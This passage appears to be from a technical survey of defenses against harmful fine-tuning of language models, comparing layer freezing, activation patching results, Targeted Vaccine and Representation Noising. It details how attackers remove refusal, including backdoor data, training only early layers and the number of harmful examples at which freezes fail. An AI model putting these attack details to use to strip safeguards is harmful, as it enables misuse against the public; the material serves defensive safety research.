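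Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with the same structure, and the number of weights in each can be calculated from the model's published dimensions. Hidden states have 4,096 entries. Two of the four attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and the other two are 4,096 by 1,024. The feed-forward network has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336.

| Part of one layer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Attention | 41,943,040 |
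| Feed-forward network | 176,160,768 |
| Two normalization vectors | 8,192 |
| Total | 218,112,000 |

Layers 6 to 12 are seven layers, so the frozen band has $7 \times 218{,}112{,}000 \approx 1.53$ billion parameters. The whole model has about 8.03 billion:

$$\frac{1.53}{8.03} \approx 0.19$$

Freezing seven of the 32 layers leaves about 81% of the model, or 6.5 billion parameters, trainable. The frozen share is about 19% rather than 22% (7/32) because about 13% of the parameters lie outside the layers, mostly in the tables that convert tokens to hidden states and hidden states back to tokens.

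LoRA usually adds no adapters to those tables, so freezing the layers removes the full 22% of trainable parameters. With rank-16 adapters on all seven large matrices of every layer, the customer would train 41.9 million parameters. Leaving out layers 6 to 12 reduces this to 32.8 million.

These percentages describe how much of the model can change, so they are a better guide to the computing resources training needs than to how much the model can learn, which they predict poorly. Adam-family optimizers store two running averages for every trainable weight, so leaving 1.53 billion weights out of the optimizer saves about 12 gigabytes of memory if each average takes four bytes.

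Freezing a middle band saves less time than one might expect. Layers 0 to 5 still train, and the signal that tells them how to change has to travel back from the output through the frozen layers:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell} = \left(I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell+1}}$$

The program can skip the gradient for a frozen layer's weights $W_\ell$, but it must still compute the gradient for that layer's input if any earlier layer is being trained. If a provider instead froze every layer from the input up to some layer, the backward pass could stop there.

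### How well SPPFT preserved refusal

Shen Li and colleagues evaluated SPPFT on the four aligned models whose bands they had located. They fine-tuned on four kinds of data and compared the results with full fine-tuning. They also ran a version that froze selected neurons, following Wei and colleagues.

Three of the four datasets were normal data, data whose answers open with a compliant phrase, and backdoor data, which teaches a model to behave differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. Compliant openings are a threat even when the rest of the data is harmless. Wei and colleagues note that the first words of an answer, such as "Sure" or "I am sorry", strongly influence what follows, so a model that learns to begin by agreeing may go on to comply.

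The harmful rate is the share of malicious test questions to which a model gives a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points it rose during fine-tuning.

| Training data | Rise with SPPFT | Rise with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.51 | 25.53 |
| Compliant openings | 2.84 | 58.03 |
| Backdoor | 4.42 | 57.93 |

SPPFT removed about 86% of the damage from normal data and more than 90% in the other two cases. Its result on normal data was far better than that of Wei and colleagues, although SPPFT froze a much smaller share of the model than they did in their largest freezes. The two evaluations used different datasets, training settings and test prompts, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to freezing layers instead of individual weights.

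This evaluation included openly harmful training data, although some later critics have written as if it did not. In the fourth scenario, Shen Li and colleagues added malicious data to 1,000 normal examples, in proportions of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the harmful rate again stayed much lower than with full fine-tuning. They also compared SPPFT with Lisa, a defense that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous weights. Once the band is known, SPPFT does not require the provider to keep a set of safety examples or spend training steps on them, as Lisa does.

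Even the 5% mixture contained about fifty harmful examples, and training on that many harmful examples alone is more than enough to remove refusal from an unprotected model. But the mixture also contained about twenty normal examples for each harmful one, so most of each training step went toward an ordinary task. The test therefore covers accidental contamination, but not a customer who uploads only harmful examples. When Lee and colleagues retested with only harmful examples, almost no refusal remained.

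The models are also small. None has more than about 8 billion parameters, and all four date from 2023 or 2024.

### What the customer loses

Freezing layers to preserve refusal is useful only if the model can still learn from fine-tuning. Otherwise, the provider could just decline the job. Shen Li and colleagues therefore measured usefulness with ROUGE-L and MMLU, and reported that SPPFT performed about as well as full fine-tuning on both.

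ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $c$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $r$, then with precision $P = c/n$ and recall $R = c/r$ the usual score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference is "the patient should take two tablets daily" and the model writes "the patient should not take two tablets daily". All seven words of the reference appear in order in the eight-word answer, so $P = 7/8$, $R = 1$ and $F = 0.93$. The score is nearly perfect for an answer that means the opposite. ROUGE-L can show that a model has picked up the style and vocabulary of the customer's data, but it is a much weaker measure of whether the answers are correct.

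MMLU mostly tests knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, so a steady score shows that training has not damaged that knowledge, but not how well the model learned the customer's task. Measurements therefore show that SPPFT causes only a small loss in word overlap and retained knowledge, but we can only infer that the loss is also small for anything harder.

The frozen band in Llama-3-8B nearly coincides with the layers that learned mathematics best in the OLMo2-7B experiments of Zhao, Gong and colleagues, which is some reason to doubt the inference. But those experiments trained only those layers, so they don't show how well a model learns when the layers are frozen. The researchers recommend training a broad region, from roughly layer 6 to layer 25 in a 32-layer model. Freezing layers 6 to 12 leaves thirteen of those twenty layers free, and they may be able to learn the same task.

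Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, point toward a lower cost. They measured how sensitive each layer is to a task before any training:

$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{N d_\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \ell} \left( \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j} \right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct response to input $x_i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $d_\ell$ is the number of parameters $\theta_j$ in layer $\ell$. A high value means that small changes to the layer's weights strongly affect the probability of the correct responses. In both mathematics and programming, the values were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again in the last layers. On this measure, freezing a middle band of layers should interfere relatively little with learning either task.

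Their method puts LoRA adapters only on layers that substantially change the direction of the hidden state, defined as a cosine similarity below 0.85 between the layer's input and output. Those layers also tended to have high sensitivity, with rank correlations between the similarity and $I_\ell$ of −0.76 to −0.91. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher in mathematics than applying LoRA to every layer. It also used 4 to 14% less memory and 10 to 30% less training time.

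The benefit for older abilities was larger. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B's average on three commonsense tests fell from 59.1% to 43.8% with adapters on every layer, but only to 58.1% with the selected layers. Choosing the layers well mattered, at least on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B:

| Adapters placed on | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 51.8% | 25.8% |
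| The same number of layers as below, chosen at random | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| Layers with low input-output similarity | 52.2% | 31.8% |

Leaving out random layers lowered the mathematics score by only 0.4 points, which suggests that LoRA on every layer has more capacity than a task like this needs. But the retention scores are less reliable for Llama-3-8B, the model that matters most for comparison with SPPFT. It scored 32.0% on the commonsense tests before training and 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on code. That gain probably came from the model getting better at giving answers in the expected format, since code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense.

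Pang and colleagues did not measure refusal, and they chose layers for learning rather than safety. Their sensitivity score is a local slope measured before training starts, so a layer that looks insensitive then could still become important over thousands of steps. Their results therefore don't directly contradict the mid-block experiments. Both studies undermine the assumption that a customer needs to train every layer to get a good result.

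Freezing may have another drawback, because refusal and ordinary ability share parameters. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those also needed for ordinary instructions, accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%. Zongmin Li and colleagues found a similar overlap in the safety neurons of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. They identified these neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat once with each of ten datasets. Of the neurons chosen at least once, 62% were chosen every time (an intersection over union of 0.62). This fell to 16% after they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

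Roughly nine in ten or more of the safety neurons chosen by all ten searches must also have served ordinary instructions. For every 100 neurons chosen by at least one search, 62 were chosen by all ten. If the exclusion removed none of the other 38, only about 7 of the 62 could be left for the ratio to fall to 0.16, since 7 of the remaining 45 is about 0.16. If it removed some of the 38 as well, even fewer of the 62 could be left.

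Such an overlap is a serious problem for methods that delete parameters but a milder one for freezing, because a frozen parameter still does everything it did before. The customer loses only the chance to adapt it to the new task.

Lee and colleagues froze many more layers and measured both refusal and task learning. They put no adapters on layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of its layers, and trained the rest on mixed data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts and learned its task.

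## What happens when the attacker knows which layers are frozen

Those mixed-data runs resemble the case of a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues also tested freezing against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and chooses the attack accordingly. This attacker trained only on harmful examples and updated every unfrozen layer. After a hundred examples, all six models had almost stopped refusing.

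The attacker hardly needs to know which layers are frozen. In a fine-tuning service, the provider's software freezes the layers, and ordinary training then changes the remaining layers in ways that make the harmful answers more likely. A customer who had never heard of layer freezing could upload the same file and get the same result, so the experiments represent a fairly weak adaptive attacker. A freeze that holds up in them might still fail against someone who designed the data with the frozen layers in mind.

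The six models are Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Lee and colleagues attacked each one with 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, using rank-16 LoRA on the attention weights. They ran every attack three times with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of examples. For most freezes, they also ran a matched control that froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model, to test whether the position of the frozen layers mattered.

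### The depth at which refusal returns

To decide which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues looked for the depth at which an attack does its damage. They used activation patching, in four steps:

1. Give the same harmful prompt to the original model and the attacked one.
2. Choose a layer. At every token of the prompt, replace the attacked model's hidden state after that layer with the original model's.
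3. Let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation and pick the next token. Pass that token to both models and repeat the replacement until the answer is complete.
4. Count how many prompts the patched model refuses, then try another layer.

Patching after the last layer gives the highest refusal rate one can expect, the ceiling. If $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate with a patch after layer $\ell$, and $G$ is the set of layers measured, the transition depth is

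$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell \in G : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ceiling}}\}$$

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch was moved to later layers. In one set of Llama-3.1-8B models attacked with a hundred examples, patching after layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, while patching after layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%. The halfway threshold used to identify layer 15 is arbitrary, but thresholds of a quarter and three quarters gave the same layer.

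Recovery of refusal depended on which prompt the restored hidden state came from. States from a harmless prompt produced refusal at most 10% of the time at any depth. States from a different harmful prompt produced about half the normal recovery in the middle layers. An intact hidden state must therefore also carry information about a harmful request to make the model refuse.

The patch at layer 15 works even though layers 16 to 31 still have their weights from the attack, so those upper layers can evidently still turn an undamaged state into a refusal. Freezing the lower layers therefore looks promising, because they would keep producing the undamaged state for the same input.

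But patching tests a mask applied after training. Replacing the whole hidden state after layer $\ell$ has the same effect as restoring layers 0 to $\ell$ of the fine-tuned model to their original weights. That model's upper layers were trained together with damaged lower layers, so they never had to remove refusal by themselves. Freezing applies the mask before training, so the upper layers are trained on undamaged states and the training objective pushes them to override refusal.

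### Freezing everything up to that depth

Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 examples, freezing every layer from the input up to roughly each model's transition depth. In earlier runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the transition occurred at layer 17 on average, so they froze the first 18 of its 32 layers. The ranges below cover the three seeds.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack with freeze | Unsafe rate, no freeze | Unsafe rate, freeze | Unsafe rate, matched control |
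|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

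The freeze did not preserve refusal on any model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it failed even though it extended two layers past the transition, which was at layer 15 in the matching unrestricted runs. On Yi-1.5-9B and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze may have been slightly too small, since some unrestricted runs had a measured transition slightly above the frozen region.

Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with the same 18 layers frozen also left refusal at 0 to 1%, so LoRA was not the reason for the failure either.

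The freeze lowered the unsafe rate on all six models, while the matched controls produced little of this reduction except on Qwen2.5-14B. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% without the freeze to 30% with it. These answers were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical.

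This benefit is still not enough for a provider facing malicious customers, since even the best result, on OLMo-2-13B, left 23% to 63% of the answers unsafe.

Lee and colleagues also tested the narrower middle bands that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* recommends for SPPFT. They used full fine-tuning, as the original method does, and again trained on a hundred harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from at least 93% on all four models to 0 to 1% on Llama-3-8B, 0 to 10% on Llama-2-7B, 1 to 5% on Phi-3-mini and 12 to 19% on Gemma-2B. Freezing an equally wide band higher up gave similar results, so the recommended position had no clear advantage against this attack. On Llama-2-7B, the higher band did slightly better, at 5 to 14%.

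### Where the damage goes instead

To find out how the attack still succeeded, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B models trained with different numbers of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

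A successful attack must have a transition above the frozen layers, because a patch inside the frozen region changes nothing. How far above is more informative. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition appeared at layer 27 or 28, although it could have appeared as early as layer 18. Patches after layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. So the damage moved only when the freeze reached the layers where it normally occurs, and it then moved up by 12 or 13 layers.

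A reverse experiment supports this. Lee and colleagues took hidden states from the attacked model, which had been trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and copied them into the original model. Copying them at layer 28 cut refusal from over 90% to zero. At the same layer, states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 78 to 85%, so the disruption from copying in another model's states explains only a small part of the loss.

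The attack also made up for having fewer trainable layers partly by changing each of them more. As the frozen region grew, the total size of the update fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted value, but the average change in each matrix that could still train rose to 1.57 times.

The other models are weaker evidence that the transition moves far. The new transition lay two layers above the frozen region on Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three on OLMo-2-13B, four on Yi-1.5-9B and four to nine on Qwen2.5-14B. On Tulu it moved only from layer 15 to 17, hardly further than the freeze forced it to. The freeze failed on all six models, but the transition jumped ten or more layers only on Llama-3.1-8B.

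### Attacks through only a few layers

A provider might respond by freezing much more of the model. Lee and colleagues tested this by leaving only the first four or the last four layers trainable.

Training only layers 0 to 3 cut refusal to at most 32% on all six models tested and produced unsafe rates of 50 to 95%. This is a serious problem for any defense that freezes a middle band. The bands for Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B both begin at layer 6, so they leave the first six layers trainable, two more than the attack needed on those six models.

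Training only the last four layers was less effective. Refusal nearly disappeared on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, and fell to 10 to 16% on OLMo-2-7B, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57 to 69% of the prompts. The answers were also less dangerous than the drop in refusals suggests. Llama-Guard rated at most 28% of the answers from Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen as unsafe.

OLMo-2 held up better still when only one or two layers at the output could train:

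| Model | Refusal, last two layers trainable | Refusal, last layer trainable | Unsafe rate, last layer trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 1–4% | 0–4% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 29–59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0% |

Freezing all but the last layer of OLMo-2-13B blocked this attack almost completely. Having few trainable weights doesn't fully explain this, because leaving the same number of layers unfrozen at the input end protected both OLMo-2 models less well. Lee and colleagues do not establish what makes OLMo-2 different, so a provider can't tell in advance whether another model will behave like it. They also did not measure how well a model can learn a customer's task when only one layer is trainable. In experiments by Zhao, Gong and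 colleagues, training only the last fifth of a small OLMo2 model already taught it less mathematics than training every layer.

### The dose at which freezing stops working

Freezing up to the transition depth worked much better when the attacker used fewer harmful examples. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen refused about as often as before the attack. The defense still worked at ten examples but had failed by twenty-five.

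| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, freeze | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The benefit was large on Llama and OLMo-2-7B and partial on Tulu and Qwen. On all four, the freeze did better on average than the matched control, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. On Yi, the control worked almost as well, so the result may only show that training fewer layers weakens a small attack. On OLMo-2-13B, neither five nor ten examples broke the unprotected model, so there was no damage for a freeze to prevent at those doses.

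In the mixed-data runs, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hundred examples in total and varied the harmful share.

| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe rate, no freeze | Unsafe rate, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

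At 5%, freezing also prevented most of the harmful answers, and the model learned its ordinary task nearly as well as it did without freezing. The researchers measured learning by the average negative log-likelihood of reference answers the model had not trained on, where lower is better. This average fell from 1.94 before training to 1.44–1.53 without freezing and 1.52–1.56 with it. By the midpoints of these ranges, the model with frozen layers kept about 88% of the improvement.

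The matched control, which froze layers 14 to 31 instead, learned the task better than either, at 1.35 to 1.37, but refused only 2 to 6% of harmful prompts. The lower layers were therefore useful both for learning the task and for removing refusal. A provider that freezes them gains protection against a small dose but loses some of the best layers for fine-tuning.

Every mixture had a hundred examples, so a 5% share always meant five harmful ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number. The pure-harm runs suggest that the number matters, since the Llama freeze failed somewhere between ten and twenty-five examples there too. If so, a customer with 10,000 examples could exceed the limit with 25 harmful ones, a share of only 0.25%. But a large amount of ordinary data might dilute the harmful examples and raise the limit. A provider would need to test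 datasets of realistic size before promising protection at any percentage.

### Why the earlier mixed-data results look better

Shen Li and colleagues found that SPPFT limited harmful behavior even when they added up to 20% malicious data to 1,000 normal examples. That is at least 200 malicious examples, far more than the fifteen that nearly eliminated refusal in the mixed-data test of Lee and colleagues. The two teams differed in several ways:

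| | SPPFT on mixed data | Lee and colleagues, mixed data | Lee and colleagues, SPPFT bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,000 normal examples plus 5, 10 or 20% malicious | 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35% harmful | 100 harmful examples |
| Frozen layers | A middle band in each of four models | Layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B | The same middle bands as SPPFT |
| Training method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on attention weights | Full fine-tuning |
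| Measure | Harmful rate | Refusal rate and unsafe rate | Refusal rate and unsafe rate |

The choice of measure probably explains some of the conflict, because freezing can lower the unsafe rate while the refusal rate stays near zero. It can't explain all of it, because Llama-Guard still rated 90 to 99% of Llama-3-8B's answers unsafe after training on harmful examples alone with the SPPFT band frozen.

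The ordinary examples in the SPPFT mixture plausibly explain much of the remaining difference, because they diluted the malicious ones. Lee and colleagues tested the same bands using only examples that rewarded compliance with a harmful request. The source of the harmful examples and the training settings may also have mattered. Lee and colleagues describe the published evaluation as using only backdoor and ordinary instruction data, so they do not try to explain the difference. Neither team ran a direct test, which would freeze the SPPFT bands under full fine-tuning, vary the number of harmful and ordinary examples separately, and report both refusal and unsafe rates.

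### Why a correct location may be impossible to defend

A layer can be important for refusal in the existing model without being the only layer that can control it. Suppose, as a simplification, that refusal depends on how far the final hidden state points along one direction $v$. Since every layer adds to the residual stream,

$$v \cdot h_L = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} v \cdot f_\ell(h_\ell; W_\ell)$$

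As an invented example, suppose the model refuses when this total exceeds 2, layers 0 to 17 contribute 5, and layers 18 to 31 contribute 1 (ignoring the small starting value). An unrestricted attack can cut the lower layers' contribution to 0, which leaves a total of 1. If a provider freezes those layers, they still contribute 5, but training can change the upper layers' contribution from 1 to −4. The total is again 1, and the model complies. The provider correctly identified the layers that contributed most to refusal in the original model, and freezing preserved their contribution, but the upper layers learned to offset it.

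Real layers do much more than add to a single sum, but Lee and colleagues found evidence that even the last layer has this kind of control over refusal. In unattacked models, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal.

Something similar seems to happen after ordinary fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an aligned model on a hundred harmless Alpaca examples and decoded its hidden states at each layer as if they were the final output. The score for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal was still present but outweighed.

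Guo and colleagues also used activation patching and found that the final layer mattered most, whereas the transitions in Lee and colleagues' unrestricted attacks came well before the end. The training data may be one reason for the difference, and the patching method is another. Guo and colleagues replaced the hidden state only at the position that produces the first token of the answer. Later layers can still use attention to bring in damaged information from the rest of the prompt, so a patch in the middle layers may restore less. A patch after the last layer passes on nearly the whole result of the other model's computation, so a large effect there is partly a product of the test itself. A provider choosing layers to freeze could therefore get different answers from two reasonable versions of the same technique.

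Research on editing facts had already shown that finding where a model stores something need not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact they added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model could no longer complete it correctly. They then restored the original states in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back:

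$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value of 1 means restoring those layers brought back the full probability. This is close to what Lee and colleagues did, except that the damage was in the input rather than in the weights.

Next, Hase and colleagues edited the model to give a false answer, using a method called ROME that changes one feed-forward matrix in a chosen layer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

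The average edit success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, even though many of the facts appeared to be stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. Trying to erase facts instead of replacing them didn't restore the expected connection between where a fact appears to be stored and where editing works. Across all the kinds of edits they tried, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success.

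The parallel with fact editing is limited because a short factual sentence is much simpler than a decision to refuse, and an editor who changes one fact has a narrower aim than an attacker who wants compliance with every harmful request. Both cases, however, involve confusing where the model currently carries information with where training could change the result.

Safety neurons overlap with those needed to follow ordinary instructions, and directions in the weights overlap in a similar way. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of base models with those of their aligned versions and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most. In five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, these directions were not specific to safety. Updates along them had unusually strong effects, increasing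 mathematical ability after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful data.

Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along these directions. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy in mathematics also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. The study concerns directions in the weights rather than whole layers, so it doesn't rule out that freezing layers could be useful. But it makes it less likely that a provider could find and protect a part of the model that affects only safety while leaving customers everything they need.

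### Models outside the tests

The freezing experiments of Lee and colleagues cover ten dense models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, counting the four with published SPPFT bands. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. The experiments don't include mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks, or reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The results could be different for either type. Several experts in one layer would give an attacker more places to make a change, while a long chain of thought might give a model more opportunities to return to refusing.

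The attacks also used only one harmful dataset, one kind of training and at most 100 harmful examples. Lee and colleagues excluded another model, Mistral-7B, because it initially refused only 16 to 18% of harmful prompts, which left too little refusal for freezing layers to protect.

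## Hardening or constraining layers instead of freezing them

Freezing fails against a large amount of harmful data because the unfrozen layers can learn to offset what the frozen layers contribute. Two alternatives leave more of the model free to change but try to make harmful changes harder. A developer can harden the model before anyone fine-tunes it, or the fine-tuning provider can alter the training to resist such changes.

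Hardening happens once and its effects stay in the weights, so it can protect the models of every customer of a fine-tuning service and, at least in principle, a published model. Altering the training process, like freezing layers, protects a model only while the provider controls the fine-tuning.

### Training refusal to survive disturbed hidden states

Vaccine is a method for the safety training that a provider carries out before offering a model to customers. It assumes that harmful fine-tuning weakens refusal by shifting the model's hidden states, so it trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs those states. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, describe the procedure and propose a cheaper version. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $\epsilon_\ell$ for the disturbance there, the objective amounts to

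$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta;\; h_1 + \epsilon_1, \dots, h_L + \epsilon_L)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model answers harmful requests safely, and $\rho$ limits the total size of the disturbance. Each training step passes through the model twice. The first pass finds the disturbance that would raise the loss fastest:

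$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{h_\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} \rVert}$$

The denominator is the norm of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. The second pass adds $\epsilon_\ell$ at every layer and updates the weights to bring the loss back down.

Disturbing every layer turned out to be worse than disturbing some of them. When Liu and colleagues disturbed only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the unsafe rate after an attack was 14.6%, compared with 23.8% when they disturbed all 32. They needed a way to choose layers without trying every combination, so they scored each layer by the size of its gradient on harmful requests paired with compliant answers:

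$$s_\ell = \lVert \nabla_{h_\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} \rVert_2, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{s_\ell}{\sum_k s_k}$$

At each step, Targeted Vaccine randomly selects eight layers with probabilities based on $p_\ell$, then perturbs and trains only those layers while freezing the rest. It rarely selects the last ten layers because their gradients were small. Like the test for safety neurons, the score uses only harmful data, so a high score is not evidence that a layer is specific to safety.

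Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model safety training on 2,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on a mix of 1,000 sentiment classification and harmful examples. The table shows the unsafe rate after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
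| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 92.0% with Targeted Vaccine, 91.6% with Vaccine and 94.4% with ordinary safety training. Selecting layers also cut the memory needed for safety training from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Eight layers were a reasonable choice, since drawing only five raised the unsafe rate to 20.4% at the 10% share, and drawing up to 17 used more memory but barely improved safety.

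Targeted Vaccine clearly improves on Vaccine here, but the advantage of either over ordinary safety training is less certain. *Antibody* tests Vaccine with the same model, task and 20% share of harmful data. The unsafe rate was 44.2% with Vaccine, almost the same as in the table, but 36.3% with ordinary safety training, so Vaccine made the model slightly less safe. The two teams used different learning rates and batch sizes for the safety training, which may explain why ordinary safety training held up much better in *Antibody* than in the table. A provider should therefore compare Vaccine with the best ordinary safety training it can achieve.

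### Removing what an attacker would build on

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out to protect models whose weights an attacker already has. They argue that ordinary safety training leaves the information needed for harmful answers inside the model and merely routes around it, so fine-tuning can recover it quickly. Their method tries to erase that information before release, using a loss with three parts:

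$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ preserves ordinary abilities. The minus sign in front of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ makes harmful answers less likely. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random noise at each layer, and minimizing it makes those states more like noise. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

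Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier rated how harmful the model's answers were, and they reported the average rating rather than the share of unsafe answers. The average was 0.05 before any attack and rose to between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defense. With Representation Noising, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and the defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. The defense depended on its noise term. Without that term, the average was 0.26 after the weakest attack and at least 0.64 after all the others. With Vaccine, it was 0.28 after the weakest attack and at least 0.70 after the rest.

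To find out which layers the defense needed, Rosati and colleagues repeated the defense training with some layers frozen and then ran three of the attacks.

| Layers frozen while training the defense | 1,000 examples, lower learning rate | 10,000 examples, lower learning rate | 1,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
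| Output table only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

**Rosati and colleagues applied these freezes only while training the defense, not during the attack.** The experiment therefore shows which layers a developer has to change to make the model resistant. It doesn't show that a provider could protect refusal by freezing layers 0 to 10 during a customer's fine-tuning.

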